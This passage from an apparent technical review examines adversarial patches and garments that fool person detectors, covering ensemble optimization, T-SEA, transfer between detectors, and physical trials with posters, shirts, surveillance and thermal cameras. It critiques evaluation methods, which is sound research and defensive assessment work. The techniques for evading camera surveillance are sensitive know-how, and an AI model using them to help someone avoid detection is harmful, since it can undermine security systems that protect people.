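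A universal pattern can transfer poorly even to a detector closely related to its surrogate. In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used the method of Thys and colleagues to make a pattern on YOLOv3-tiny, a small version of YOLOv3. On the 288 Inria test photographs, the pattern lowered YOLOv3-tiny's mAP to 1.39, on a scale where the detector's own predictions on unaltered images score 100. The full YOLOv3 scored 66.12 with the same pattern, 76.22 with a grey patch and 13.89 with a pattern made on YOLOv3 itself, which gives a transfer ratio of 0.16.

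### The ensemble objective

An ensemble attack replaces the single detector in the objective with a weighted sum over several. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, give the general form, which in the notation used earlier is:

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\mathbb{E}_{I,\theta}\Big[S_m\big(R_\theta(I,P)\big)\Big]$$

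Here $M$ is the number of surrogates, $S_m$ summarizes the scores that surrogate $m$ still gives, and $w_m$ is that surrogate's weight. Researchers have used the same approach for thermal clothing.

Wu and colleagues add the terms, giving every surrogate the same weight. However, their sum includes every candidate box of every detector, so a detector with more candidates or higher scores contributes more to it.

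Every detector in the sum is a surrogate, so success against it is white-box. Transfer can be measured only on detectors left out of the sum. Abstracts do not always make this distinction clear. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports in its abstract that its patterns reduced YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 to 13.19 and 29.20 percent, but both figures come from a pattern optimized on those two models.

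### Fixed and adaptive weights

With fixed weights, the optimization can lower the total by defeating the easiest surrogate and neglecting the others. Tan and colleagues therefore let the weights change along with the pattern. With $L_m$ as the remaining loss on surrogate $m$, their objective is:

$$\min_{P}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m L_m(P)\;-\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(w_m-\frac{1}{M}\Big)^2$$

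The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The inner step moves weight toward the surrogate that still detects people best, and the outer step changes the pattern to lower the new total. The last term pulls the weights toward equality. If two surrogates have remaining losses of 0.8 and 0.2, all the weight would go to the first without this term. With it, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 when $\gamma$ is 1, and they approach one half each as $\gamma$ grows.

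Zhu, Zhou and colleagues also use adaptive weights, but they reduce the weight of surrogates with large losses so that these do not dominate the optimization. "Adaptive weighting" in an abstract can therefore mean giving the hardest surrogate either more weight or less.

The gain from adaptive weights has been large in one published case and small in the others. When Tan and colleagues optimized a pattern against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 with adaptive weights, the AP on Faster R-CNN, which was not in that ensemble, was 60.91, compared with 62.44 for equal weights. Combining YOLOv3 with Faster R-CNN was much harder, and none of the five sets of fixed weights they tried gave a pattern that worked well on both. The equal-weight pattern left YOLOv3 at 82.66, hardly below the 85.28 for a plain blue patch, even though it had been optimized against YOLOv3. Adaptive weights brought YOLOv3 down to 45.09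 and Faster R-CNN to 47.10. On YOLOv2, which was not in this ensemble, the AP was 59.64 with the adaptive pattern, 69.88 with the best fixed-weight pattern and 76.94 with the blue patch.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues used an ensemble of YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and left out SSD. Removing the adaptive weights raised SSD's mAP from 32.08 to 32.18. They describe adaptive weighting as important, but a difference of 0.1 may well be chance. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues repeated one optimization ten times and changed only the random seed, the success rate varied by up to 3.75 percent. Adaptive weights seem to matter when a fixed sum gives too little weight to one surrogate, but to add little when the fixed sum already works.

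### Ensembles compared with their best member

A pattern optimized against a useful ensemble should beat one optimized against the ensemble's best single member when both are tested on a detector used to make neither. Tan and colleagues' results allow this comparison because they also optimized patterns against each surrogate alone and kept YOLOv4 and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone out of every ensemble. The Faster R-CNN they used as a surrogate has a VGG16 backbone. The figures are person AP on Inria photographs.

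| Pattern made on | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain blue control | 90.85 | 85.89 |
| YOLOv2 | 49.49 | 73.83 |
| YOLOv3 | 84.97 | 85.82 |
| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 86.61 | 78.16 |
| YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | 44.05 | 71.98 |
| YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 74.23 | 73.48 |
| All three | 70.85 | 74.95 |

The pattern made on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together clearly beats the patterns made on either one alone, both of which are weak. Adding YOLOv3 to YOLOv2 improves the attack less, by 5.44 points on YOLOv4 and 1.85 on the second Faster R-CNN. Adding Faster R-CNN to that pair cancels the gain. YOLOv4's AP rises from 44.05 to 70.85, so the three-detector pattern is much weaker there than the one made on YOLOv2 alone. Adding Faster R-CNN also doesn't help on the second Faster R-CNN, although that target is the most similar to the added surrogate.

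Wu and colleagues found much the same three years earlier. They optimized patterns against three ensembles of detectors, each of which included YOLOv2 and a version of R50-FPN. The next table gives person AP on COCO photographs for the four detectors that were in none of the ensembles.

| Pattern made on | R50-C4 | R50-C4, retrained | YOLOv2, retrained | YOLOv3, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey control | 45.9 | 49.6 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
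| R50-FPN | 20.9 | 21.1 | 12.9 | 40.3 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 25.7 |
| YOLOv2 and R50-FPN | 20.0 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 38.8 |
| YOLOv2 and retrained R50-FPN | 19.7 | 20.2 | 9.7 | 34.1 |
| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and retrained R50-FPN | 21.1 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 33.6 |

On R50-C4, the ensemble patterns and the YOLOv2 pattern are within 1.4 AP points of each other. On the retrained YOLOv3, AP is 33.6 with the best ensemble pattern and 25.7 with the YOLOv2 pattern. The result on the original YOLOv3 is even harder to explain, because AP is 29.8 with the three-detector pattern, which was optimized against that detector, and 18.1 with the YOLOv2 pattern, which was optimized without it.

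Wu and colleagues summarized their ensemble patterns as better than the Faster R-CNN patterns but worse than the YOLO ones. The comparison with YOLO is too broad. The YOLOv2 pattern is better overall, but the three-detector pattern beats the YOLOv3 pattern on all eight detectors in the full matrix except YOLOv3 itself.

In the same paper, however, the ensemble patterns were the most effective against R50-FPN and R50-C4 on photographs from Pascal VOC and Inria. This includes the VOC-trained versions of these detectors, which no ensemble had used. All of these targets were Faster R-CNNs, and an assessor who tested only them would conclude that ensembles improve transfer, the opposite of what the retrained YOLOv3 results suggest.

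### Imitating several detectors with one

Finding several suitable detectors and optimizing against all of them takes time and computing power. T-SEA, short for "transfer-based self-ensemble attack", uses one surrogate and varies it instead. Huang, Chen and colleagues start from an analogy with ordinary machine learning, where a model trained on too few examples memorizes them and does badly on new ones. In a pattern's optimization, the photographs and the detector play the part of the examples, so a pattern made on one detector may fit that detector too closely. They borrow a standard bound on the error for unseen examples:

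$$R_{\text{new}}\;\le\;R_{\text{seen}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log c+\log(1/\sigma)}{N}}$$

$R_{\text{seen}}$ is the error on the examples used, $N$ is the number of those examples, and $c$ measures how complex the learned object may be. The bound holds with probability $1-\sigma$. More examples or a simpler object should narrow the gap.

T-SEA varies both the photographs and the detector. It makes small, natural-looking changes to the photographs. Many detectors contain blocks that each add a correction to their input, and T-SEA randomly strengthens or weakens these corrections so that each step of the optimization uses a slightly different model. It also erases random parts of the pattern during optimization, so that the pattern doesn't depend on any single part. The bound motivates this design but doesn't guarantee that it will work, because it assumes that the examples are independent samples of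 what the pattern will later be used against. Neither variants of YOLOv2 nor two or three models chosen for convenience meet that assumption.

The group made patterns on each of eight detectors and tested each pattern on the other seven, none of which was used to make it. The table gives the average mAP over those seven. With grey patches, the average would be about 73 to 76.

| Surrogate | Method of Thys and colleagues | T-SEA |
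|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 36.46 | 9.16 |
| YOLOv3 | 57.19 | 40.28 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 61.83 | 47.93 |
| YOLOv4 | 36.17 | 14.18 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 55.90 | 42.35 |
| YOLOv5 | 48.25 | 19.59 |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.75 | 10.91 |
| SSD | 51.61 | 19.29 |

T-SEA improves on the older method for every surrogate, by 14 to 32 points. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, the transfer ratio averages 0.91 for T-SEA and 0.60 for the older method, each relative to patterns the same method makes on the target itself. But the choice of surrogate matters about as much as the method. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, the older method leaves 26.75, a stronger attack than T-SEA achieves with YOLOv3, YOLOv3-tiny or YOLOv4-tiny.

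Almost three quarters of the gain with YOLOv2 came from optimizing better on the same unchanged surrogate, not from imitating other detectors. Huang, Chen and colleagues first made small improvements to the ordinary optimization routine, which alone lowered the average from 36.46 to 16.59. Adding the random variation then lowered it to 9.16.

The group also measured each kind of variation separately, with YOLOv5 as the surrogate. From a starting average of 48.25, varying the photographs gave 42.42, varying the detector gave 39.40 and erasing parts of the pattern gave 32.54. Using all three gave 19.59. Erasing parts of the pattern was the most effective of the three, although it does not imitate a second detector. The starting point is doubtful because the paper labels it as the improved routine but elsewhere gives the same two figures for the older method. If the label is wrong, the drop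 to 19.59 may be partly due to the improvements to the routine.

Covering had an unusually large effect in these tests. A grey patch alone lowered the detectors' scores by 18 to 38 points on Inria, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that a noise patch lowered YOLOv2's score by only about 4 points. On YOLOv2, Yan and colleagues report 5.66 for the older method and 1.73 for T-SEA. These figures match those of Huang, Chen and colleagues to the second decimal, so they are probably not an independent confirmation. If the TriPatch experiments used the same setup, covering may also explain more of TriPatch's reported transfer than the other Inria results suggest.

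### T-SEA in other groups' tests

Cao and colleagues described T-SEA in 2025 as the state of the art in transfer between models, with the advantage of needing only one surrogate. The AdvSerial comparison by Huang and colleagues, a different group, seems to contradict this, since YOLOv8n, YOLOv10n and YOLOv12n kept a recall of about 95 to 98 percent against T-SEA's YOLOv2 pattern.

That comparison is a poor measure of what T-SEA can do. AdvSerial kept the pattern area the same for every method, but its 3D scenes seen from above probably put flat patches such as T-SEA's at a disadvantage. In these scenes, T-SEA's pattern hid only 46.29 percent of people from YOLOv2, its surrogate. The pattern had lost much of its effect even without a change of detector, so weak transfer alone cannot explain the high recall on newer models. The three newer models also came out after T-SEA, whose tests included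 no detector newer than YOLOv5.

AdvPatch is a fairer comparison for T-SEA, since it is also a flat patch made on YOLOv2 and Inria photographs. In the same scenes, T-SEA hid fewer people than AdvPatch from four of the five detectors, including YOLOv2.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues found no advantage for T-SEA either, and viewpoint can't explain their result, because they pasted flat patterns onto ordinary photographs. On COCO, with YOLOv5 as the surrogate, AdvPatch left SSD at 37.47 and Faster R-CNN at 33.57, while T-SEA left them at 40.06 and 34.41. The T-SEA paper had reported a similar test on COCO photographs of people, in which T-SEA was well ahead, averaging 38.87 on left-out detectors against 52.54 for AdvPatch. The two tests differ in at least one important way. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues averaged over all object classes, so their figures are weaker evidence about hiding people. Still,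 both groups that compared T-SEA with AdvPatch while promoting their own method found no such lead, and T-SEA's lead is largest in its own paper's tests on Inria, the dataset used to optimize the pattern.

None of these papers compares the two methods fairly. A fair test would optimize both methods' patterns on the same recent surrogate and the same kind of scene, then evaluate them alongside a grey control on detectors that neither method had used.

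### What decides the gain

The results only partly support the usual explanation that ensembles should transfer because their surrogates are varied. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues tried every pair of YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN, leaving each detector out once. On COCO photographs, the pair of YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN left SSD at 32.08, better than the 37.47 for AdvPatch made on YOLOv5 alone. The pair of YOLOv5 and SSD left Faster R-CNN at 33.87, no better than the 33.57 for the same AdvPatch. That pair also left YOLOv5 at 33.09, whereas the pair of Faster R-CNN and SSD left it at 28.15 without using YOLOv5 at all. A second surrogate may therefore help, make no difference, or even make a pattern worse against the first one. Which detectors an ensemble contains evidently matters, and their number or variety is a poor guide to how well its patterns will transfer.

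Another possible explanation is that a single pattern lacks the capacity to defeat very different detectors, but the difficulty in these cases was probably in finding such a pattern, since a sum of several losses can be harder to optimize than one. Tan and colleagues' results are consistent with limited capacity. Their pattern for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 left those two at 13.19 and 29.20, and the new pattern they made after adding Faster R-CNN left the same two at 27.90 and 45.35. But Huang, Chen and colleagues made a pattern on YOLOv2 alone that left all eight of their detectors, including Faster R-CNN and SSD, at 20.55 or lower, so one image can evidently defeat many detectors at once.

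A hardening experiment by Tan and colleagues gives some indirect support for this view. They retrained YOLOv3 on images that contained their joint pattern for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. Its AP against the pattern made on YOLOv2 alone then rose from 61.45 to 89.98, close to its score without any pattern. Against the pattern made on YOLOv3 alone, it rose only from 30.87 to 62.75. The joint pattern therefore seems to have resembled the YOLOv2 pattern more than the YOLOv3 one. The optimization may have found a slightly better YOLOv2 pattern rather than an even compromise, which would also explain why adding YOLOv3 changed so little on the detectors left out of the optimization.

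Much of the apparent gain from an ensemble depends on which single-detector pattern it is compared with. In the experiments of Wu's and Tan's groups, ensembles outperformed the patterns made on YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN, which were weak, but did worse or only slightly better than the YOLOv2 pattern. The quality of the best single surrogate, and of the optimization on it, therefore explains these results better than variety or capacity does. That quality depends on more than the architecture, since Faster R-CNN was a weak surrogate for Wu and colleagues but one of the best for Huang, Chen and colleagues.

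The choice of test models can hide or exaggerate any gain from optimizing a pattern against several detectors. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) documents this on a far larger scale, though for deepfake detectors. Across 60 detectors and 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each attack, transfer depended on the combination of surrogate, attack and target. A low success rate from one surrogate, or a low average over many pairs, could hide a target's vulnerability to attacks made with another surrogate. If person detectors behave the same way, testing with one ensemble pattern is not a safe substitute for testing separately with patterns from several strong single surrogates.

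## Physical trials with printed patterns and clothing

In a physical trial, researchers print a pattern, photograph or film someone with it, and run a detector on the images. The pattern has to stay effective despite the changes introduced by printing, creases, lighting and the camera. If the detector is not the surrogate, the pattern also has to transfer. A low success rate on such a detector can come from these physical changes, poor transfer or both.

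### Separating the two losses

To tell the losses apart, a tester needs to measure the pattern's effect on both the surrogate and the target detector, in software and in photographs. Each of these four measurements needs a control pattern. Testing the photographs on the target takes almost no extra work, because the same photographs can go through both detectors, which also keeps the person, pose and light unchanged.

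Suppose a pattern hides 80 percent of people from its surrogate detector in software and 50 percent in photographs, so it keeps 50/80, or 0.625, of its effect. If it hides 40 percent from the target detector in software, one would expect it to hide 0.625 × 40, or 25 percent, in photographs. A measured rate of 10 percent would mean that the pattern loses a larger share of its effect on the target than on the surrogate when photographed.

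That outcome is plausible because detectors report a person only above a confidence threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and a pattern lowers a person's best score to 0.1 on the surrogate and 0.4 on the target, it fools both detectors in software. If printing and photography weaken the pattern enough to raise each score by 0.15, the surrogate still misses the person at 0.25, but the target reports them at 0.55. A pattern that barely transfers in software may therefore fail to transfer at all in print.

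Many published trials test the photographs only on the surrogate. These white-box trials measure how much of a pattern's effect is lost between software and camera, but they provide no evidence about transfer. In Cheng and colleagues' trial of DePatch, for example, three people carried posters or wore clothing with patterns made on YOLOv2, and the researchers ran YOLOv2 on 108 video frames for each condition. They counted a frame as a success if the detector's confidence in the person or its box's overlap with the true box was below 0.5. The table gives the success rates in percent.

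| Pattern and carrier | 1.5 m | 3 m | 4.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch, poster | 12.04 | 59.26 | 0.00 |
| AdvTexture, poster | 56.48 | 81.48 | 16.67 |
| DePatch, poster | 70.37 | 89.81 | 83.33 |
| AdvTexture, clothing | 77.78 | 100.00 | 33.33 |
| DePatch, clothing | 100.00 | 100.00 | 86.42 |

On the detector it was made for, the AdvPatch poster succeeds in more than half the frames at 3 m but in none at 4.5 m. Its failure on Faster R-CNN at 4.5 m would therefore not show whether the attack transfers. A physical transfer test needs a white-box result at the same distance, in the same light and with the same carrier.

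The DePatch results are limited even as white-box evidence. The comparison includes no poster with an unoptimized pattern. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their pattern sometimes produces person boxes in the wrong place instead of removing them, and their success rate counts both outcomes as successes.

### Posters, paper dolls and shirts

Wu and colleagues ran the most informative early trials, because they tested photographs of the same posters on several detectors. They photographed ten posters at 15 places, taking four photographs of each poster at each place to cover two distances from the camera and two heights at which the person held the poster. They also took 30 photographs without a poster, for a total of 630. Three of the ten posters were controls: a plain white one, the crop from Seurat's painting and the YOLOv2 pattern upside down. The main text gives neither the distances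 in meters nor the number of people who held the posters.

The other seven posters all carried patterns optimized at least partly on YOLOv2, so their results on YOLOv2 are white-box. The pattern optimized on YOLOv2 alone lowered AP the most overall, and its results on R50-FPN and FCOS are black-box. Patterns that worked well in digital tests also tended to work well as posters, but each step from digital to physical testing weakened the effect.

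In software, the YOLOv2 pattern removed almost three quarters of the person AP of R50-FPN, one of the Faster R-CNN models. In the photographs, R50-FPN was the most robust detector and lost only a little accuracy. Poor transfer cannot fully explain this difference, because one of the posters carried the YOLOv2 pattern that the group had continued to optimize on R50-FPN itself. The printed patterns seem to have lost much more of their effect on R50-FPN than on YOLOv2, a difference that a single black-box success rate would hide.

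By contrast, the YOLOv2 poster fooled FCOS, an anchor-free detector, while the control posters did not. The group had used no anchor-free detector as a surrogate, so this is good evidence that a printed pattern can transfer to another kind of detector.

Wu and colleagues then tried to find out why posters do worse than the same patterns in software. They considered three causes:

- The camera and its software change the image, for instance through pixelation and compression.
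- Pasting a pattern in software leaves artifacts at its border that help the attack, and a real poster does not have them.
- A large printed poster differs in color and texture from the image file.

The group tested these ideas with what they call paper dolls. They printed 20 photographs from COCO, laid small printed patterns on the people in them, photographed them again and ran YOLOv2 on the new photographs. A small, flat paper print reproduces the image file closely, and nobody has to hold it. The dolls did only slightly better than the posters, though they should have done much better if large-format printing were the main problem. The group concluded that the imaging process, meaning camera processing, pixelation and compression, causes most of the loss in effectiveness.

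The doll results make large-format printing an unlikely main cause, but they do not clearly separate the effect of imaging from the loss of helpful border artifacts. A paper pattern laid on a paper photograph has no software border, so losing those artifacts would weaken the pattern on dolls and posters alike. Photographing a print of an image that already contained the pasted pattern would have kept the border and changed only the imaging. The dolls were also tested only on YOLOv2, so the results explain the loss of effectiveness on a surrogate but do not show whether the camera weakens patterns as much on other detectors.

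To test clothing, the group took 360 photographs of one person. In 320 of them, the person wore one of eight adversarial shirts and was photographed at ten places, from the front and back and at two distances. In the other 40, the person wore no adversarial shirt. Sweatshirts with YOLOv2 patterns succeeded about half the time on YOLOv2 and did not transfer well to other detectors. Because each shirt appears in only 40 photographs, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent. Results from one wearer also may not apply to people of other builds.

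The shirts looked more effective by AP than by success rate, because detectors that did find the wearer often drew several fragmented boxes.

The detectors vulnerable to the shirts were not all the same as those vulnerable to the posters. FCOS resisted the shirts, so testing it only with posters would have overestimated the threat from clothing. The shirt trial used only ordinary clothes as a control, with no shirt that was grey or had the pattern upside down. An ordinary shirt covers the torso as much as a patterned one, so hiding part of the body is less of a concern than with posters, but the comparison cannot show how much any loud, unfamiliar print would have reduced detection.

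### The adversarial T-shirt and adversarial texture

*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also tested a pattern printed on clothing. The pattern, which later papers call AdvTshirt, evaded YOLOv2 in 74 percent of cases in software and 57 percent on a real shirt. YOLOv2 was the surrogate in both tests, so the 17-point drop comes from the move from software to camera and includes no loss from transfer.

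For comparison, the group printed the pattern of Thys and colleagues on a T-shirt, where it succeeded only 18 percent of the time, again on its own surrogate. Thys's group had designed the pattern for stiff cardboard, and a T-shirt creases as its wearer moves. Cheng and colleagues later tested the same pattern on posters and found a similarly low rate of 12.53 percent, averaged over all their conditions. Both groups were promoting rival methods, but their similar results make it unlikely that either printed the pattern badly.

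Xu and colleagues wrote that transfer "largely drops in the physical environment", and gave this as their reason for optimizing one pattern against YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together. Success against either detector would be a white-box result, so this ensemble attack does not measure how weak physical transfer was.

Xu's and Wu's groups reached conflicting conclusions about simulating creases. Xu's group simulated how cloth deforms on a moving body and considered this essential to the shirt's success. Wu's group added a simulation of the same mathematical type and found that it made both posters and shirts less effective and did not help transfer. They thought the simulation made optimization harder, which is consistent with the pattern also being weaker in software tests. Both results may be right, because Xu's group fitted its simulation to recordings of a real shirt, whereas Wu's used random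 deformations.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, addressed a different physical problem, the change in viewing angle as a person turns. A single pattern on the chest works only while it faces the camera, because from the side only a distorted fragment is visible. Their texture, AdvTexture, covers a whole garment, and any part of it is meant to fool the detector. Three people wore T-shirts, skirts or dresses and turned slowly in front of a camera 1.38 m above the ground, usually 2 m away. The group filmed each person once indoors and once outdoors and took 32 frames from each video, giving 192 labeled frames per garment. The comparison included a texture of repeated random colors. This is a better control than ordinary clothing because it helps distinguish the effect of the optimized pattern from that of any brightly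 colored pattern.

Hu and colleagues applied their method to several detectors in turn, so the statement in their introduction that the clothes lowered the detection performance of "different detectors" is not evidence of transfer. A garment that works on the detector it was made for provides white-box evidence, however many such pairs are tested. In the software test by Cheng and colleagues, the YOLOv2 texture lost nearly all its effect on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, which is a reason to expect little effect from it on an unfamiliar system. The 192 frames also amount to far fewer than 192 independent trials, because the 32 frames recorded as a wearer turns closely resemble one another.

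### Patterns on a screen

Live trials are hard to repeat because the person's position, the lighting and the poster's angle change when a tester swaps one poster for another. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, removed most of this variation. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, they put a flat screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and showed each pattern in the same place. They filmed from 2 to 9 m away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above and below. They used a blank screen and random noise as controls.

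The group recorded the detector's highest score in each frame and averaged these scores instead of reporting a success rate. This avoids choosing a threshold and shows how close a pattern comes to working, but it does not give the share of frames in which the detector would miss the person.

The patterns, made on YOLOv2, generally became weaker as the camera moved away. The scores for the cut-outs also fell with distance when the screen showed only noise or nothing, so without these controls a tester could have attributed misses to the patterns that were caused by distance alone. Even in this controlled setting, the results jumped suddenly between neighboring distances, which the group suspects was due to the imaging process and the ambient light. If a pattern's effect varies this much on a cardboard figure in a laboratory, an outdoor trial at one or two distances can easily give an unrepresentative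 result.

The researchers also ran the physical test on detectors other than the surrogate. In software, their patterns had transferred well to the small versions of YOLOv5 and less well to larger versions and to Faster R-CNN. They write only that the physical "transferability results were not good enough to be reported", and attribute this to the degradation between the digital and physical worlds.

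That sentence may be the most useful physical evidence on transfer since the trials of Wu and colleagues, although it contains no number. It fits the idea that the two losses together can be worse than either suggests. It also documents a bias in the published record. If other groups leave out failed physical transfer tests, the published successes overstate how well an unselected pattern would work, and the papers give no way to tell by how much. Bagley and colleagues were open about leaving out their failed results, but a table of them, with the same controls, would have helped people who defend such systems more than another white-box success.

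A screen is an imperfect substitute for a garment because it emits light rather than reflecting it, and it doesn't reproduce printing errors or creases. A cardboard figure is flat, so a detector may be less likely to recognise it as a person, especially from the side. The screen trials are therefore better for comparing patterns than for estimating how often a real wearer would go undetected. The group tried one of its own patterns and AdvPatch on real people who moved, turned and stretched. According to the picture caption, the patterns failed in most cases where the position or rotation changed.

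### TriPatch at close range

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, the 2026 paper that introduced TriPatch, demonstrates transfer and physical effect in separate experiments. Yan and colleagues tested transfer in software, and they do not name the surrogate or target detector for the physical trial. They used YOLOv5 for their software example images and their tests of the method's components, so the physical trial may well have used it as both surrogate and target.

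Volunteers wore a printed patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side. The researchers repeated each of the nine combinations of distance and angle 20 times, for a total of 180 runs, and published the success rates only as a chart. They did not state how many volunteers took part. They compared the results with those for people who wore no patch, so there was no printed control.

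Few surveillance cameras film people from as close as 1.5 m, which the paper calls a far-range condition for surveillance. The patch fills much more of the image at that distance than it would at the distances in other trials. At half a meter, a camera is unlikely to capture the whole body, which can make a person harder to detect with or without a pattern. With 20 runs per combination, a single run changes the rate by 5 percentage points, so small differences between the distances could easily be due to chance.

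Yan and colleagues conclude that the detection system "completely fails" when volunteers wear a printed TriPatch, and elsewhere that the patch is acceptably effective at an angle. The second conclusion is closer to what a quantitative trial of this kind can support. Neither conclusion addresses whether the printed patch works on a detector it was not made for.

### AdvSerial with a surveillance camera

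The AdvSerial trials come closer to real surveillance. Huang and colleagues used a camera from Hikvision, a large maker of surveillance equipment, to film people in printed garments. They mounted it 3 m above the ground indoors and 5 m outdoors. In the outdoor distance test, the subject walked between 5 and 30 m from the camera, so the downward viewing angle ranged from about 45 degrees at the nearest point to 9.5 degrees at the farthest. They counted a detection as a failure if the class was wrong or if the confidence or overlap was 0.5 or less.

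In the best-known result from these trials, YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images, an attack success rate of about 75 percent. Its mean confidence for "person" fell from 84.30 to 39.38 percent. The garment's pattern was made using YOLOv5, so this is a white-box result, although one caption in the paper describes YOLOv5n as both the black-box and the white-box model.

The group also made ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors, of people in different postures. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the detector still found the wearer, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

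| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| NatPatch | 75.42 | 79.18 | 88.65 | 85.34 | 82.51 | 72.86 |
| AdvTexture | 8.42 | 21.67 | 61.34 | 53.28 | 48.93 | 16.75 |
| AdvReal | 14.36 | 23.41 | 52.18 | 57.35 | 41.76 | 12.48 |
| AdvSerial | 8.73 | 17.58 | 29.27 | 35.63 | 15.82 | 7.54 |

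AdvSerial worked least well when the wearer was walking, the most common posture in front of a street camera. The detector found the walking wearer about a third of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute this to moving arms, which cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the body. Ordinary clothing is the only unoptimized garment in the comparison, although the same paper tests white, grey and random patterns in software.

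The rows for the older patterns could be the only physical transfer results in the paper, but the paper does not make clear which detector scored them. AdvSerial was made on YOLOv5n for this trial, while the older patterns were again the released versions for YOLOv2. If YOLOv5n scored all the garments, AdvTexture transferred remarkably well, with a standing wearer detected only 8.42 percent of the time. That would be hard to reconcile with Cheng's software test, and in Huang's own simulated scenes AdvTexture hid only 40 percent of people even from YOLOv2. If YOLOv2 scored the older garments, those rows are white-box results and cannot be compared fairly with AdvSerial's.

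Two further tests involved five detectors: YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR. In one, the group photographed wearers from all sides, with a pattern made for each detector, so these results are white-box too. The patterns for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 worked from most directions, but their success rates fell close to zero in a few sectors behind the person. In simulation, the group had reported success rates of at least 95 percent from behind. The photographed and simulated tests varied the viewing angle in different ways, but the difference in results is a reason for caution about using rendered scenes to predict results in photographs.

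The distances in this test are also unclear. The group says it used the outdoor setting, with the camera 5 m above the ground, but gives the distance between camera and subject as 3 m. Even the head of a person of ordinary height would be more than 3 m from a camera that high. If the 3 m was measured along the ground, the camera pointed down at about 59 degrees, well outside the range the paper states for its outdoor trials.

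In the walking test, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR were more reliable than the YOLO models at close range, but their performance declined with distance. The text does not specify whether each detector was tested on a pattern made for it or all were tested on the same one, so the two detectors' better results could reflect either weak transfer or robustness even to patterns made for them.

Misses at the far end of the walk can come from small, dim images as well as from the pattern, and only a control garment at the same distance could separate these causes. The camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and spans 87.6 degrees, so a torso half a meter wide covers about 100 pixels at 5 m but only about 17 at 30 m, too few to preserve much of a detailed pattern. In poor light, the detectors lost 2 to 5 m of their reliable range even with ordinary clothing. The paper's discussion claims high effectiveness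 up to 40 m, which is 10 m farther than the longest distance it describes for the trial.

These trials used a real surveillance camera, so they are better evidence about optics, resolution and mounting height than trials with a phone at eye level. However, the Hikvision camera supplied only the video, and the group ran publicly available detectors, trained on COCO, on the recordings, so the trials did not test a commercial surveillance system. A commercial analytics product may use a different detector, trained on the vendor's own footage, with its own confidence threshold and with tracking that keeps following a person through a few missed detections. An assessor who sees "commercial camera" in a paper should therefore check which software processed the video before applying the success rate to an installed system.

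## Thermal cameras and detectors that combine visible and thermal images

An ordinary camera records the light a person reflects, while a thermal camera records the heat radiation they give off. Thermal cameras work without light, so they suit perimeter surveillance and driver assistance at night. Their detectors are often standard designs, such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN, trained on thermal images. For these systems, transfer raises three questions: whether a printed color pattern affects a thermal detector, whether a pattern made for one thermal detector works on another, and whether one pattern can hide a person in both visible and thermal images.

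### What a thermal camera records

Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, simulate thermal images with the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the power that a surface radiates per unit of area:

$$j=\varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^4$$

$T$ is the absolute temperature and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. The emissivity $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the surface radiates compared with an ideal one. Color does not appear in the formula, so two parts of a printed shirt with the same temperature and emissivity look the same to a thermal camera, even if one is black and the other white. A surface at 34 °C radiates about 20 percent more than an equally emissive one at 20 °C, so a person stands out against a cool background whatever is printed on the shirt. This applies to cameras that record emitted heat, not to night-vision cameras that light the scene with an infrared lamp and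 record the reflection.

Sunlight creates an exception, because dark colors absorb more of it and become warmer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, photographed printed colors with a visible and a thermal camera at the same time and found that the colors differed in the thermal image too. They describe the effect with a heat balance:

$$T_{\text{surface}}=\Big(\frac{\alpha G}{\varepsilon\sigma}+T_{\text{ambient}}^4\Big)^{1/4}$$

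Here $G$ is the strength of the sunlight and $\alpha$ is the share of it that the color absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. At night $G$ is zero, every color settles at the ambient temperature, and the pattern disappears from the thermal image. Long and colleagues argue that the effect is consistent because sunlight reaches a surface in both sunny and cloudy weather, but their argument doesn't cover night, when thermal cameras are most useful.

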